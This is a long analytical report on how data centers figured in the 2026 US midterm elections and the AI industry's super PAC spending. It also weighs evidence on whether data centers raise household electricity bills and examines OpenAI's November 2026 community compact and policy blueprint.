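Data centers were also prominent in two other Senate races. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran ads calling the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won 50% to 45%. Lundry cites a report that the Republicans' Senate committee warned in an August memo that the issue was "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck." In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham, whom she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline". Ads against Graham also linked data centers to the cost of living, accusing her of caring more about a data center than about living expenses.

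### What the AI industry spent

The AI industry also spent money on these elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but cannot give money to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Most of it came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

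The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's co-founder and president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The super PAC had said the couple would give a second $25 million in 2026, but they did not. Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that there were no plans to donate more and that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

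Brockman had described the gift as personal, and OpenAI wrote in a blog post that no outside political group spoke for the company. Some employees were not reassured, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Salon (2026) reported that the Brockmans had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. OpenAI promised to listen to local communities two days after an election in which its president had been a major donor to the other side of the argument about regulation.

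Leading the Future's largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that it mostly avoided close races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an analysis of election filings in which The Intercept found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. Its general election spending reached about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

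The big exception was South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million backing Graham and lost. An affiliate, Build American AI, spent at least $2.54 million on television in Ohio, according to a DeSmog analysis cited by Ruddock, but all 21 local measures there went against data centers.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First is a rival, and the Democratic wave probably explains much of the outcome, since most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. Counting wins and losses can also overstate the industry's success. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI super PACs won every race that their candidates were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers. The clearest conclusion is only that the industry's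 money did not rescue the candidates who most needed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Was the result an "electoral wipeout"?

Data centers lost all but one of the local measures, usually by large margins. Many outlets went further and described them as losers of the whole election. Newsweek called data centers "the big loser" of the midterms, and *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) treated hostility to them as the main lesson of the Democratic victory. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) pointed to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district.

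The evidence from races for office is much weaker. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were AI boosters. But boosters were common among Republicans, and the party was losing for many reasons. To show that these members lost because they supported AI, Newsweek would need to compare them with Republicans in similar districts who were more skeptical of AI.

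Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to an analysis of campaign advertising cited by Reason. Before the election, campaign operatives from both parties had told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly. Reason suggests that Democrats gained little by attacking data centers because Republicans had also turned against them. Democrats may also have used these ads more in difficult races, where they would have done worse anyway.

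Abbott and Ramaswamy both lost even though they had backed limits on data centers. Voters may not have believed them, particularly Abbott, who had courted the industry for years, or may have cared more about other things. Democrats had gained seven Senate seats by the morning of November 5, and Trump was unpopular on almost every issue. Reason argues that data centers mattered a great deal, but still calls it "silly" to credit the Democrats' margins to a single issue.

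Opposition to data centers probably helped Democrats and may have decided some close races, but no published result shows how many votes it changed. The phrase "electoral wipeout" fits 40 local decisions far better than it fits the defeat of the Republican Party.

### Did voters want conditions or a stop?

Gioino argues that voters wanted companies to give more in return for building data centers, not to stop building them. Most of the winning candidates' proposals fit this reading. The moratoriums in Texas and elsewhere are meant to last until lawmakers pass new rules. *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026) reports that many of the new Democratic winners want companies to pay for infrastructure, bring their own power, give up tax breaks and stop using nondisclosure agreements. Curi also notes that Democrats run Virginia, the country's largest data center hub,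 and that labor unions are among the industry's biggest supporters.

The local votes fit it less well. Lundry, who tracked 47 measures, calculated the average share for the side that wanted restrictions:

- 79% in votes on a specific project
- 78% for bans on data centers of any size
- 71% for bans above a certain size or power use
- 51% for general rules on development, such as required public votes, or 57% without Harwood

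Support was highest where a vote would simply block something. If people had mainly wanted better terms, the last group should have done best. The comparison is imperfect because different towns voted on each type, and the general rules did not mention data centers. Perry's conditions on tax breaks did mention them, and passed with 87%. This is only one measure, but it suggests that conditions can be very popular when people know what they apply to.

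Gioino's argument fits Wilmington less well. The developer's deal there had reportedly collapsed over the summer, so residents no longer had a specific offer to improve. About 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezonings.

Distance may explain more of the opposition than either reading does. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Many people seem willing to accept data centers as long as they are built somewhere else. A company can offer such people money, quieter equipment or protection from higher bills, but the polls described here did not test how many would change their minds in return.

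## Do data centers raise other people's electricity bills?

Data centers can raise or lower other customers' bills, depending mainly on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays to expand it. Most studies of US prices up to 2024 found no increase, or a small decrease. Since then, data centers have added billions of dollars to power costs in the region that includes Ohio, and projections for Virginia and Texas show higher household bills. Voters therefore had more reason to worry about electricity prices in some states than in others.

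### How the costs reach households

Data centers raise other people's bills most directly when they require new equipment. A campus that draws hundreds of megawatts may need a substation, long-distance transmission lines and sometimes a new power plant. The utility pays for construction first, then recovers the money, plus a profit, through its prices over several decades. A data center usually pays for equipment that serves only its own site, but all customers share the cost of lines that strengthen the wider network.

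Much of the argument about shared costs concerns PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or parts of 13 states, including Ohio, according to Power Magazine. Lapp (2026), who heads the Maryland agency that represents household utility customers, the Office of People's Counsel, told PJM's annual meeting in May that its last three major rounds of grid projects would cost $22 billion, overwhelmingly because of data centers. Maryland customers are bearing $2 billion of that, although the state has few data centers to help pay for it. Lapp's office had just filed a complaint about these costs with FERC, the federal energy regulator, so this is one side's account of an ongoing dispute.

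Bills can also rise when the market price of power goes up. Grid operators run the cheapest available power plants first and bring in more expensive ones as demand grows. In wholesale markets like PJM's, the most expensive plant needed at a given time generally sets the price for all the power sold. A new data center can therefore raise the price of power for customers who use no more than before.

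PJM has a second market, for capacity, in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. PJM forecasts that peak and holds an auction to cover it. New plants take years to build, so when the forecast comes close to the available supply, the price jumps. Electricity suppliers then pass the cost on to their customers. Because the auction relies on a forecast, a data center can raise the price before it is built.

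The third way bills can rise is when a data center project is canceled or downsized, because somebody still has to pay for what the utility has already built. In a hypothetical case where a canceled campus leaves costs of $60 million a year and one million households have to cover them, each household would pay $60 a year until the equipment was paid off.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025) warned PJM that large losses in the data center business could leave existing customers with these costs. Households can't easily avoid them, since only one company can deliver power to most homes.

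### How a large customer can lower bills

Much of what a utility spends does not depend on how much power it sells. It has to maintain its poles, wires and substations and pay off its old investments regardless. A large new customer can take over part of these fixed costs and leave less for everyone else to pay.

An example with invented numbers shows when this works. A utility has $1 billion of fixed costs a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so fixed costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new campus then uses another 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the equivalent of drawing about 900 megawatts around the clock. The example assumes that all customers, including the campus, pay the same average price.

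| Yearly costs the campus adds | Total yearly costs | Average per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $1.4 billion | 7.8 cents |
| $800 million | $1.8 billion | 10 cents |
| $1 billion | $2 billion | 11.1 cents |

The break-even point is $800 million in added costs, which is 10 cents for each new kilowatt-hour, the same as the old average. If the campus adds less than that, everyone's price falls. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would save about $220 if the campus added $400 million, and pay about $110 more if it added $1 billion.

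A falling average price doesn't prove that households are better off, because large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households do. Suppose the campus adds $600 million in yearly costs but pays only $400 million. The average price across all customers falls to 8.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the other customers now have to cover $1.2 billion, so their price rises from 10 cents to 12.

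### What happened to prices up to 2024

A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, found that retail electricity prices tended to rise less than average in states where demand grew, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the energy consulting firm E3, reports that a more recent study from the laboratory found much the same pattern, except in the PJM region.

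These correlations could mislead because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Low prices would then attract data centers rather than result from them. Watten and colleagues tried to address this by using the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. The idea is that the plan helps predict where companies later built data centers but has no effect of its own on power prices, after accounting for each state's population and economy.

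Watten and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered average household electricity prices by about 0.4%. From 2019 to 2024, capacity grew by 160% in the average household's state, which they estimate made that household's electricity about 6% cheaper than it would otherwise have been. They attribute this to shared fixed costs and to new power plants that were cheaper than the old ones.

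The result has some weak points. The highway plan is not a strong predictor of data center construction, although the paper also uses a statistical test designed for that problem. Highways might also have affected power prices in other ways, such as by attracting factories. Two of the three authors work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from utilities. The paper also warns that a shortage of new supply could reverse the effect.

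Still, their figures suggest that data centers did not cause most of the price increases of those years. California's average price rose nearly 40% from 2021 to 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, and few data centers opened there relative to demand. In Virginia, data centers use more than 20% of the electricity, yet prices rose at about the average rate. Nationally, electricity prices rose 5.2% a year over the same period, slightly less than consumer prices overall.

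Statewide averages could hide small local price increases. E3 describes a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average price increase in a group of US counties after their first data center arrived.

E3 (2026) also modeled what Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, would have charged in 2023 if its data center demand had not grown. Dominion's actual household price was 13.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. That was lower than in 98% of the 2,187 scenarios without the growth, in which the price ranged from 13.4 to 13.8 cents. CloudHQ, a data center company, paid for the study, but even if its estimates are right, the average saving was small, at about $2 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

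### Capacity costs in the PJM region

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM's capacity market, where the price has risen from $28.92 to $325 per megawatt per day, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026). The report calls data centers the main reason the region risks running short of power.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimates what each auction would have cost without data centers. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the latest auction, which covers the year from June 2028, to data centers, or 38.2%. Over the last four auctions, the data center share was $29.4 billion, or 46.2% of the total.

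Customers will not necessarily pay all of this. According to Power Magazine, PJM pointed out that the $16.4 billion is the price multiplied by the amount of capacity. Some utilities own their plants or have separate contracts, which shields them from the auction price. The monitor's comparison also can't fully show what would have happened without data centers, since owners might have closed more old plants if demand had been lower.

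Data centers have already raised wholesale power prices in PJM. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power there cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours), up from $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity prices. If suppliers passed on all of that $11.10 difference, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $11 more each month.

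That estimate leaves out any effect on the price of energy itself or on transmission (Utility Dive, 2026). Energy prices caused most of the year's increase, but data centers were not responsible for all of that. The energy price averaged $155 in January and $48 in June. Data centers use power fairly steadily through the year, so winter weather and fuel prices probably contributed more to the January spike.

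In the December 2025 auction, for the year starting June 2027, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in capacity costs to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for data centers that companies had not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If some never open, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

In an August 2026 letter, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030*, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked the grid operator PJM to prevent excessive prices in its next capacity auction. The office cited PJM's plan to check large projects more strictly and the "adverse and worsening climate for local approvals of data centers". Projects blocked by local votes can lower the capacity price, and therefore power bills across the region, only if PJM removes them from its demand forecast.

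On November 19, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reported that the monitor and several state advocates wanted PJM to postpone the December auction until it had cut data centers from the forecast. They argued that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily and would threaten grid reliability.

### Projections for Virginia and Texas

Virginia's legislative watchdog, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), concluded in late 2024 that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them but that further growth would probably raise costs for others. It also warned of greater financial risks for utilities. If demand grew without limits, Dominion's household customers could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, according to Axios' *Richmond's data center boom could raise your power bill* (2025).

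This is consistent with E3's finding that Dominion's customers saved $2 a month in 2023. The first data centers could use spare capacity on a grid that customers were already paying for. Later ones need new power lines and plants, and JLARC expects that building enough of them will be difficult.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed projection for Texas. It places 371 announced data center projects, totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, at their reported locations in a model of the Texas grid. The model then calculates which plants and lines to build, how wholesale prices would change and how much of the cost would reach households.

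In the paper's main case, household power costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices cause 68% of the increase, and charges for new transmission cause the rest. A promise like OpenAI's to pay for the infrastructure its sites need could therefore cover every new line and still leave households with most of the increase.

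The estimate depends on the weather and heavily on what gets built. With weather from other recent years, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. If companies can build gas plants next to the data centers, it falls to 0.92 cents, because less power has to travel over crowded lines. But local residents may also object to a gas plant, and the deal that Ashville's voters rejected included one.

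The effect on household costs also depends on how many projects companies build. If they build a quarter of the announced capacity, wholesale prices add 0.67 cents to household costs. At three-quarters they add 0.76 cents, and at full capacity 1.12 cents, so most of the increase comes from the first and last quarters. Since many announced projects are never built, the main case is probably closer to an upper estimate than to a forecast.

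### Why the findings differ

The table compares the main estimates. The dollar figures for PJM and Texas assume that a household uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and that suppliers pass on the full cost.

| Source | Place and period | Effect on household bills |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | US, 2019–2024 | About 6% lower prices |
| E3 | Dominion customers in Virginia, 2023 | $2 a month lower |
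| Monitoring Analytics | PJM region, first half of 2026 | $11 a month higher, from capacity costs alone |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, projected for summer 2030 | $16 a month higher |
| JLARC | Dominion customers in Virginia, projected for 2040 | $14 to $37 a month higher |

Timing explains much of the difference. The two estimates of lower bills use data from 2024 or earlier, but PJM's higher capacity prices didn't reach customers until June 2025. Data centers are also growing much faster now than they did in those years. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) reports that data centers now use about 4.5% of US electricity and that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects roughly 11.8% by 2030. Any reduction in bills that depended on spare capacity may not last as demand grows that much.

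The effect on bills also depends on regional rules. Where a utility owns its power plants, regulators set prices largely by what those plants cost, so a jump in the market price affects households less. In Ohio, households buy power at prices that follow the market, and PJM's auctions affect them more directly. A data center in Virginia can raise the capacity price that a family in Ohio pays. The bans that towns approved in November did not protect their residents from this cost.

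Even within one state, location can make a large difference. Zhou and colleagues tested the same 5 gigawatts of extra demand at six places in Texas, assuming nothing new was built. Near Houston, the grid fell short by about 35 gigawatt-hours over the season. At Childress, a small town in the north of the state, the shortfall was more than 500 times as large.

The studies also measure different things. The monitor counts only the cost that data centers add to the capacity market, and does not subtract what other customers save when data centers share fixed costs. Watten and colleagues estimate the net effect on the average household price. Neither approach is wrong, but the $11 does not measure the full effect of data centers on anyone's bill.

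Bills also rise for many reasons unrelated to data centers. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* lists storm damage and wildfires among the causes. It argues that growing demand, including from data centers, speeds up existing cost pressures and adds some new ones.

### How large-load tariffs protect other customers

Most of the protection in a large-load tariff comes from four terms:

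- A minimum payment makes the customer pay for most of the capacity it reserved, whether or not it uses it.
- A long contract keeps those payments coming for enough years to cover a large part of the investment.
- An exit fee applies if the customer cancels or leaves early.
- Collateral, a form of financial assurance, gives the utility something to collect if the customer goes bankrupt.

Utilities also want collateral, because a minimum payment is worth little if the company behind the project has no money.

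In the invented cancellation example, the abandoned equipment cost households $60 million a year, or $60 each. If a contract had required the developer to cover 85% of that, the developer would owe $51 million a year and each household would pay $9. But the lower bill would last only as long as the contract. AEP Ohio's tariff sets its 85% minimum for up to 12 years, while grid equipment can take several decades to pay off.

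There is some evidence that such terms discourage speculative projects. AEP Ohio said in 2025 that data center demand waiting to connect in its area had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after the tariff took effect. This should reduce the risk that the utility builds lines nobody needs. It does not show that anyone's bill went down, and some companies that left may have gone to other utilities. Virginia has also created a separate class of electricity prices for data centers, which the American Action Forum's *Virginia’s New Data Center Electricity Rate Class* describes.

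Very strict terms could also backfire. They may be right for a crowded grid, but at a utility with plenty of spare capacity they might drive away a customer that would have paid part of the fixed costs all customers share.

More importantly, a utility's tariff does not control wholesale prices. A data center in Ohio can pay for its own lines, meet every minimum payment and still push up the capacity price for the whole PJM region. Monitoring Analytics therefore wants PJM to buy capacity for data centers in a separate auction, outside the ordinary capacity market, so that the data centers pay for it themselves.

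PJM fell short of its target for reserves and planned a special purchase of backup power supplies for the fall of 2026. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost, and PJM delayed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

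## What did OpenAI promise on November 5, 2026?

In the National Community Compact, OpenAI promised to pay for the electricity and grid equipment that its future US campuses need, publish more information about each site, and consult residents before the plans are final. OpenAI also asked governments, in the Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, to impose similar duties on all developers and to make campuses easier to build and connect to the grid.

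Most of the compact's promises are to do or publish something, and residents can check whether OpenAI has done so. Far fewer appear to set limits for a campus, such as a maximum for noise or water use. The table lists the main promises as reported by EconoTimes and by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. Both summaries are short, so the compact may define some terms more precisely than they do.

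| Subject | What OpenAI promised | What residents could check |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A local compact for each campus, with residents involved while plans can still change | When OpenAI consulted them and published the local compact |
| Follow-up | A local contact for the life of the campus, and yearly progress reports | Whether the contact answers and the reports appear |
| Electricity | Payment of the full cost of power and related infrastructure | The utility's charges, if they are public |
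| Changed or canceled projects | Financial assurance before major spending begins | The amount and date of the guarantee |
| Water | A water plan for each site, and a preference for closed-loop or low-water cooling | The cooling design and the published water use |
| Construction and noise | Published construction plans and independent noise studies | Noise levels from year to year |
| Secrecy | No NDAs with public officials, with some exceptions | What officials have signed |
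| Jobs | Job forecasts, work with unions and training providers, and yearly hiring reports | Actual hiring against the forecast |
| Local investment | Sustained funding for priorities chosen with residents | How much OpenAI pays, and for what |

### Local compacts and consultation

OpenAI plans to adapt the national compact's commitments to each site and publish the result as a local compact. In August, when it joined a large project in Ohio, OpenAI (2026) said that a compact there would turn its general principles into "specific, public measures". The local compacts could therefore include figures that are missing from the national one. These figures would be most useful to residents if OpenAI published them before the council voted on the site.

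OpenAI promised to involve residents "while project plans can still change", as EconoTimes puts it, which leaves the timing open. Plans can still change before a company buys land, when residents could still persuade the council to refuse the project. They can also change after the council has rezoned the land but before engineers finish the design, when residents might only be able to get a row of generators moved farther from their homes.

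An OpenAI spokesperson told Sataua that communities would have "a say in how they're built", which suggests influence over a data center's design more than over the decision to build it. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, gave themselves a stronger power on November 3, because a large project on the old General Motors site now needs their approval.

It is also unclear who would speak for residents. OpenAI could negotiate with elected officials, hold open meetings or choose a panel, and each approach would probably produce different priorities. The complaints about late notice in Harwood, North Dakota, suggest that the timing of meetings matters as much as their number.

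The local contact and the yearly reports are among the easiest promises to verify. Deutscher writes that both would start once construction is under way, which is too late to help residents who are still forming an opinion of a proposal. Neither summary says whether anyone outside OpenAI would check the figures in the reports. However, OpenAI has said it will publish annual independent audits for its planned campus in Georgia, according to the Data Centre Magazine article *OpenAI*.

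### What "full cost" covers

Any customer pays for the electricity it uses, so the value of this promise depends on what OpenAI counts as the full cost. Deutscher describes that cost as the electricity and grid upgrades the data centers require, including new overhead power lines. That definition clearly covers a substation or a line that serves only the campus, but data centers usually pay for that equipment already.

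OpenAI's share of the cost is harder to determine for shared equipment. Suppose a campus needs a $300 million transmission line, and the utility builds a larger one for $400 million because other customers will need the extra capacity later. OpenAI could owe $300 million, or a share based on how much of the line it uses, which might be less. A utility commission or federal regulators would normally decide how to divide the cost. OpenAI could offer to pay more than its assigned share, but neither summary says that it would.

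The promise also appears not to cover a new campus's effect on the market price of power. In the Texas projection by Zhou and colleagues, that effect cost households more than the new lines did.

A company can reduce this effect by adding new power supply along with new demand. OpenAI said in January that its partner SB Energy planned to build generation and storage to supply most of the power for their campus in Milam County, Texas. The summaries of the compact don't mention a promise to do the same at every site, which would protect households from more of the cost than a promise to pay for infrastructure does.

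Residents may also struggle to verify what OpenAI pays. Utilities often keep their contracts with large customers confidential, and OpenAI could argue that its power prices are competitively sensitive. Residents may have to rely on the utility commission to check, since it can usually see these contracts.

### Financial assurance

OpenAI says it will provide financial assurance before major spending begins, to protect other customers if it delays, shrinks or cancels a project. The utility's spending matters most, because ratepayers may have to repay it. Utilities can start ordering equipment well before a developer starts on the buildings, so a guarantee provided only when OpenAI begins spending on construction could come too late.

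The summaries don't give the size of the guarantee, either in dollars or as a share of the utility's costs. If a utility spent $300 million to serve a campus that OpenAI then canceled, and the guarantee covered $100 million, other customers could have to pay the remaining $200 million.

The value of a guarantee also depends on who backs it. If a bank issues a letter of credit, the utility can collect from the bank even when the developer has run out of money. The developer's own guarantee would be worth much less then. OpenAI is growing quickly but depends on outside funding, and it said in August that it would pay for its Ohio capacity partly with capital from investors. A utility would therefore have good reason to ask for security from a bank.

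Martucci (2026), in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*, describes Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research on how large-load tariffs are changing. These tariffs can include a ramp schedule, which sets out how much power a customer will take each year as its site grows. Such a schedule would give "delayed" and "reduced" a precise meaning. If it called for 500 megawatts in 2029 and the campus drew only 200, anyone could see that the campus was 300 megawatts short.

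OpenAI's promise may add little where a strict tariff such as AEP Ohio's already applies. It adds more where the utility has no such rules, if OpenAI offers comparable terms there.

### Water and power use

How much water a data center uses depends largely on how it is cooled. Many sites use evaporative cooling, which removes heat by letting water evaporate, so they need a constant supply of new water. A closed-loop system instead recirculates the same liquid, which absorbs heat from the computers and releases it elsewhere, often to outdoor air using large fans. After the first filling, it needs little extra water.

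OpenAI stated a preference for closed-loop or low-water cooling, so it could still choose another system where it judged that to be better. Air-cooled systems usually need more electricity than evaporative ones, especially in hot weather, and their fans can be noisy. A town with plenty of water and a strained grid might reasonably prefer evaporative cooling. A water plan for each site allows that choice, but residents would know the most water a campus could take only if the local compact set a firm limit.

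OpenAI also promised to publish how much water and electricity each site uses. This would help settle arguments about individual campuses, though a yearly total can hide the days of heaviest use. A campus that used 36.5 million gallons of water in a year would average 100,000 gallons a day, but it might use several times that during a heat wave, when the town's supply was also strained. The November measure in Grove City, Ohio, uses a daily figure of 500,000 gallons, and a yearly total wouldn't show whether a site had exceeded it.

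Yearly electricity totals have the same weakness. Grid operators plan for the hours of highest demand, so a campus that cut its use sharply in those hours could ease the strain on the grid while its yearly total barely changed. Hourly or monthly peak figures would be more informative.

### Construction plans and noise

The two summaries differ on when residents would see the noise findings. Deutscher reports that OpenAI will share construction plans and noise projections before construction begins. EconoTimes reports that it will publish construction plans and independent noise studies before operations begin, and then every year. Both could be right if OpenAI plans to share projections first and measurements later.

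Noise is much cheaper to prevent than to fix. Before construction, engineers can choose quieter fans, move the generators or leave more space between the equipment and nearby homes. Once the buildings are up, engineers are mostly limited to adding barriers and replacing equipment.

OpenAI promised yearly noise studies, but the summaries include no maximum noise level and no duty to fix a campus that is louder than predicted. Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved noise limits. If OpenAI wrote a decibel limit into each local compact, the yearly studies would show whether the campus was meeting it.

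The usual decibel scale for environmental noise gives less weight to low-pitched sound, so a steady hum can bother neighbors without adding much to the reading. A single yearly study could also miss the noisiest periods, such as hot nights and backup generator tests. OpenAI would commission the studies itself, according to Sataua, but it could let residents help choose the consultant, the measuring points and the dates.

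### Limits on nondisclosure agreements

Deutscher reports that OpenAI pledged not to use NDAs. Sataua reports a narrower promise, that OpenAI will not require public officials to sign one as a condition of discussions or negotiations. Under that version, OpenAI could still offer an NDA, and officials in a small town that wanted the investment might find it hard to refuse.

Under both versions, OpenAI would still seek protection for security information, trade secrets, and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information". Some of these exceptions are reasonable, since a town doesn't need to publish the layout of a building's security system, and most states' public records laws already protect trade secrets.

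"Competitively sensitive" could cover much more. Developers often want to hide the company's name, the site's size and how much power it needs, because landowners might raise their prices or a competitor might buy the land first. Residents need the same facts to decide whether they support a project. OpenAI calls the exceptions narrow, but neither summary specifies who would decide what they cover.

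OpenAI could solve most of this problem by clearly listing what it will always disclose before a council votes on a site, such as its name, the planned megawatts, the expected water use and any tax breaks it has requested. Officials could then keep security details private without hiding the project itself.

### Jobs and local investment

OpenAI's job promises are mainly about information and training. The company said it would publish the number of jobs it expects at each campus, work with unions and training providers to prepare residents for them, and report each year on hiring and apprenticeships. Towns could then compare the forecast with the result, which they often can't do after a company has received its permits.

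The comparison works only if OpenAI counts jobs the same way each time. A forecast of 6,000 construction jobs could mean 6,000 people on site at once, or 1,000 people each working there for six years. OpenAI would also need to say whether "local" means the town, the county or anywhere within driving distance, and whether contractors' employees count. The summaries include no minimum for the number of jobs or the share of local workers.

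The promise of local investment is the least specific part of the compact. OpenAI commits to sustained funding for priorities chosen with residents, but the summaries give no yearly amount and no formula linking the money to the size of a campus. OpenAI has named sums for particular places, such as a $4.8 million grant for school meals in Effingham County, Georgia, but a future host town can't calculate from these what it would receive.

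The value of the grants to a town also depends on any tax breaks the campus receives. If a campus gave a town $5 million a year but was exempt from $20 million a year in local taxes, the town would have less money for its own priorities than if it had collected the tax, though it might still be better off than with no campus. Neither summary includes a promise by OpenAI to turn down tax breaks, but OpenAI does address them in the blueprint.

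### What the blueprint asks governments to do

OpenAI argues that voluntary commitments by companies need support from federal, state and local rules. The table divides OpenAI's proposals into those that impose duties on developers and those that help them, and compares each with the promises that EconoTimes and Deutscher report.

| Proposal | Duty or help | Has OpenAI promised this for its own campuses? |
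|---|---|---|
| Require developers to cover their electricity costs and provide financial assurance | Duty | Yes |
| Require public reports on water, energy, noise and hiring | Duty | Yes |
| Limit NDAs with public officials | Duty | Yes |
| Make the terms of tax incentives public, with measurable commitments and ways to recover the money | Duty | None reported |
| Have developers share purchasing plans early so that local suppliers can compete | Duty | None reported |
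| Have employers use hiring forecasts to help train residents | Duty | Largely |
| Make it easier to connect campuses that can cut their power use | Help | Deutscher reports a promise to cut use |
| Speed up transmission upgrades | Help | Needs government action |
| Restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity | Help | Needs government action |

Most of the proposed duties would cost OpenAI little beyond what it has already promised, and they could help it compete. If OpenAI pays for grid upgrades and posts guarantees while a rival leaves those costs to ratepayers, the rival can build more cheaply. A rule that applies to every developer would remove that advantage. Households would still benefit, because they would gain protection from all developers, including those that have promised nothing.

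Many regulators were also already moving toward similar cost rules. Martucci reports that the number of large-load tariffs has risen sharply since early 2025. Patel (2026) reports in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* that Congress and the White House were both working in July to stop large data centers from shifting grid costs to other customers. Martucci also reports that the average size at which the tariffs start to apply has risen. A commission that adopts OpenAI's proposal would need to choose a threshold, and a high one would exclude smaller data centers from the rules.

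The tax proposal could add more to OpenAI's own obligations. In a hypothetical deal, a city gives up $20 million a year in taxes in return for 200 permanent jobs, but the developer creates only 120. A rule that recovered money in proportion to the shortfall would return 40% of the tax break to the city, or $8 million a year. Such a rule works only if the original deal states the number of jobs and the public can see it.

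OpenAI asked for better terms on tax incentives, not an end to them. Some politicians in Texas and Ohio want to go further and abolish their states' exemptions for data centers. Rules for recovering money are also hard to apply to a sales tax exemption, because a state often grants it automatically to any company that qualifies and may never negotiate a job target for a particular site.

OpenAI's requests to Congress would mostly help the company build, though other electricity customers could also benefit. New transmission lines can bring in cheaper power from other areas, but they also create disputes over land and costs, like the one in Maryland. Faster construction would make it more urgent to settle who pays.

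Congress cut back tax credits for wind and solar power in 2025. Restoring them would make new power plants cheaper to build, and the extra supply could hold down prices for households and data centers. Federal taxpayers would pay for the credits. OpenAI's promise to pay its own way doesn't cover subsidies for the power it buys.

### How flexible campuses could connect sooner

The proposal on flexible loads may be the most valuable one to OpenAI because it could save years of waiting for new power plants and lines. Flexible loads are customers that can cut their power use when supply is short. In a hypothetical example, a grid can supply 10,000 megawatts. Demand reaches 9,600 megawatts during a few hot afternoons and stays below 8,800 for the rest of the year.

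A new 1,000-megawatt campus would raise the peak to 10,600 megawatts, so the utility would have to add 600 megawatts of supply before connecting it. If the campus agreed to cut its use by 600 megawatts on those afternoons, the peak would be 10,000 megawatts and the utility could connect it without waiting. The campus could run at full power for the rest of the year. A real grid would also need a reserve for breakdowns, so the campus would have to cut somewhat more.

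A data center can draw less power from the grid by delaying some computing work, moving it to another site or switching to batteries. It can also run its backup generators, but these expose neighbors to noise and exhaust fumes. Residents who negotiate a local compact would want to know which method OpenAI intends to use.

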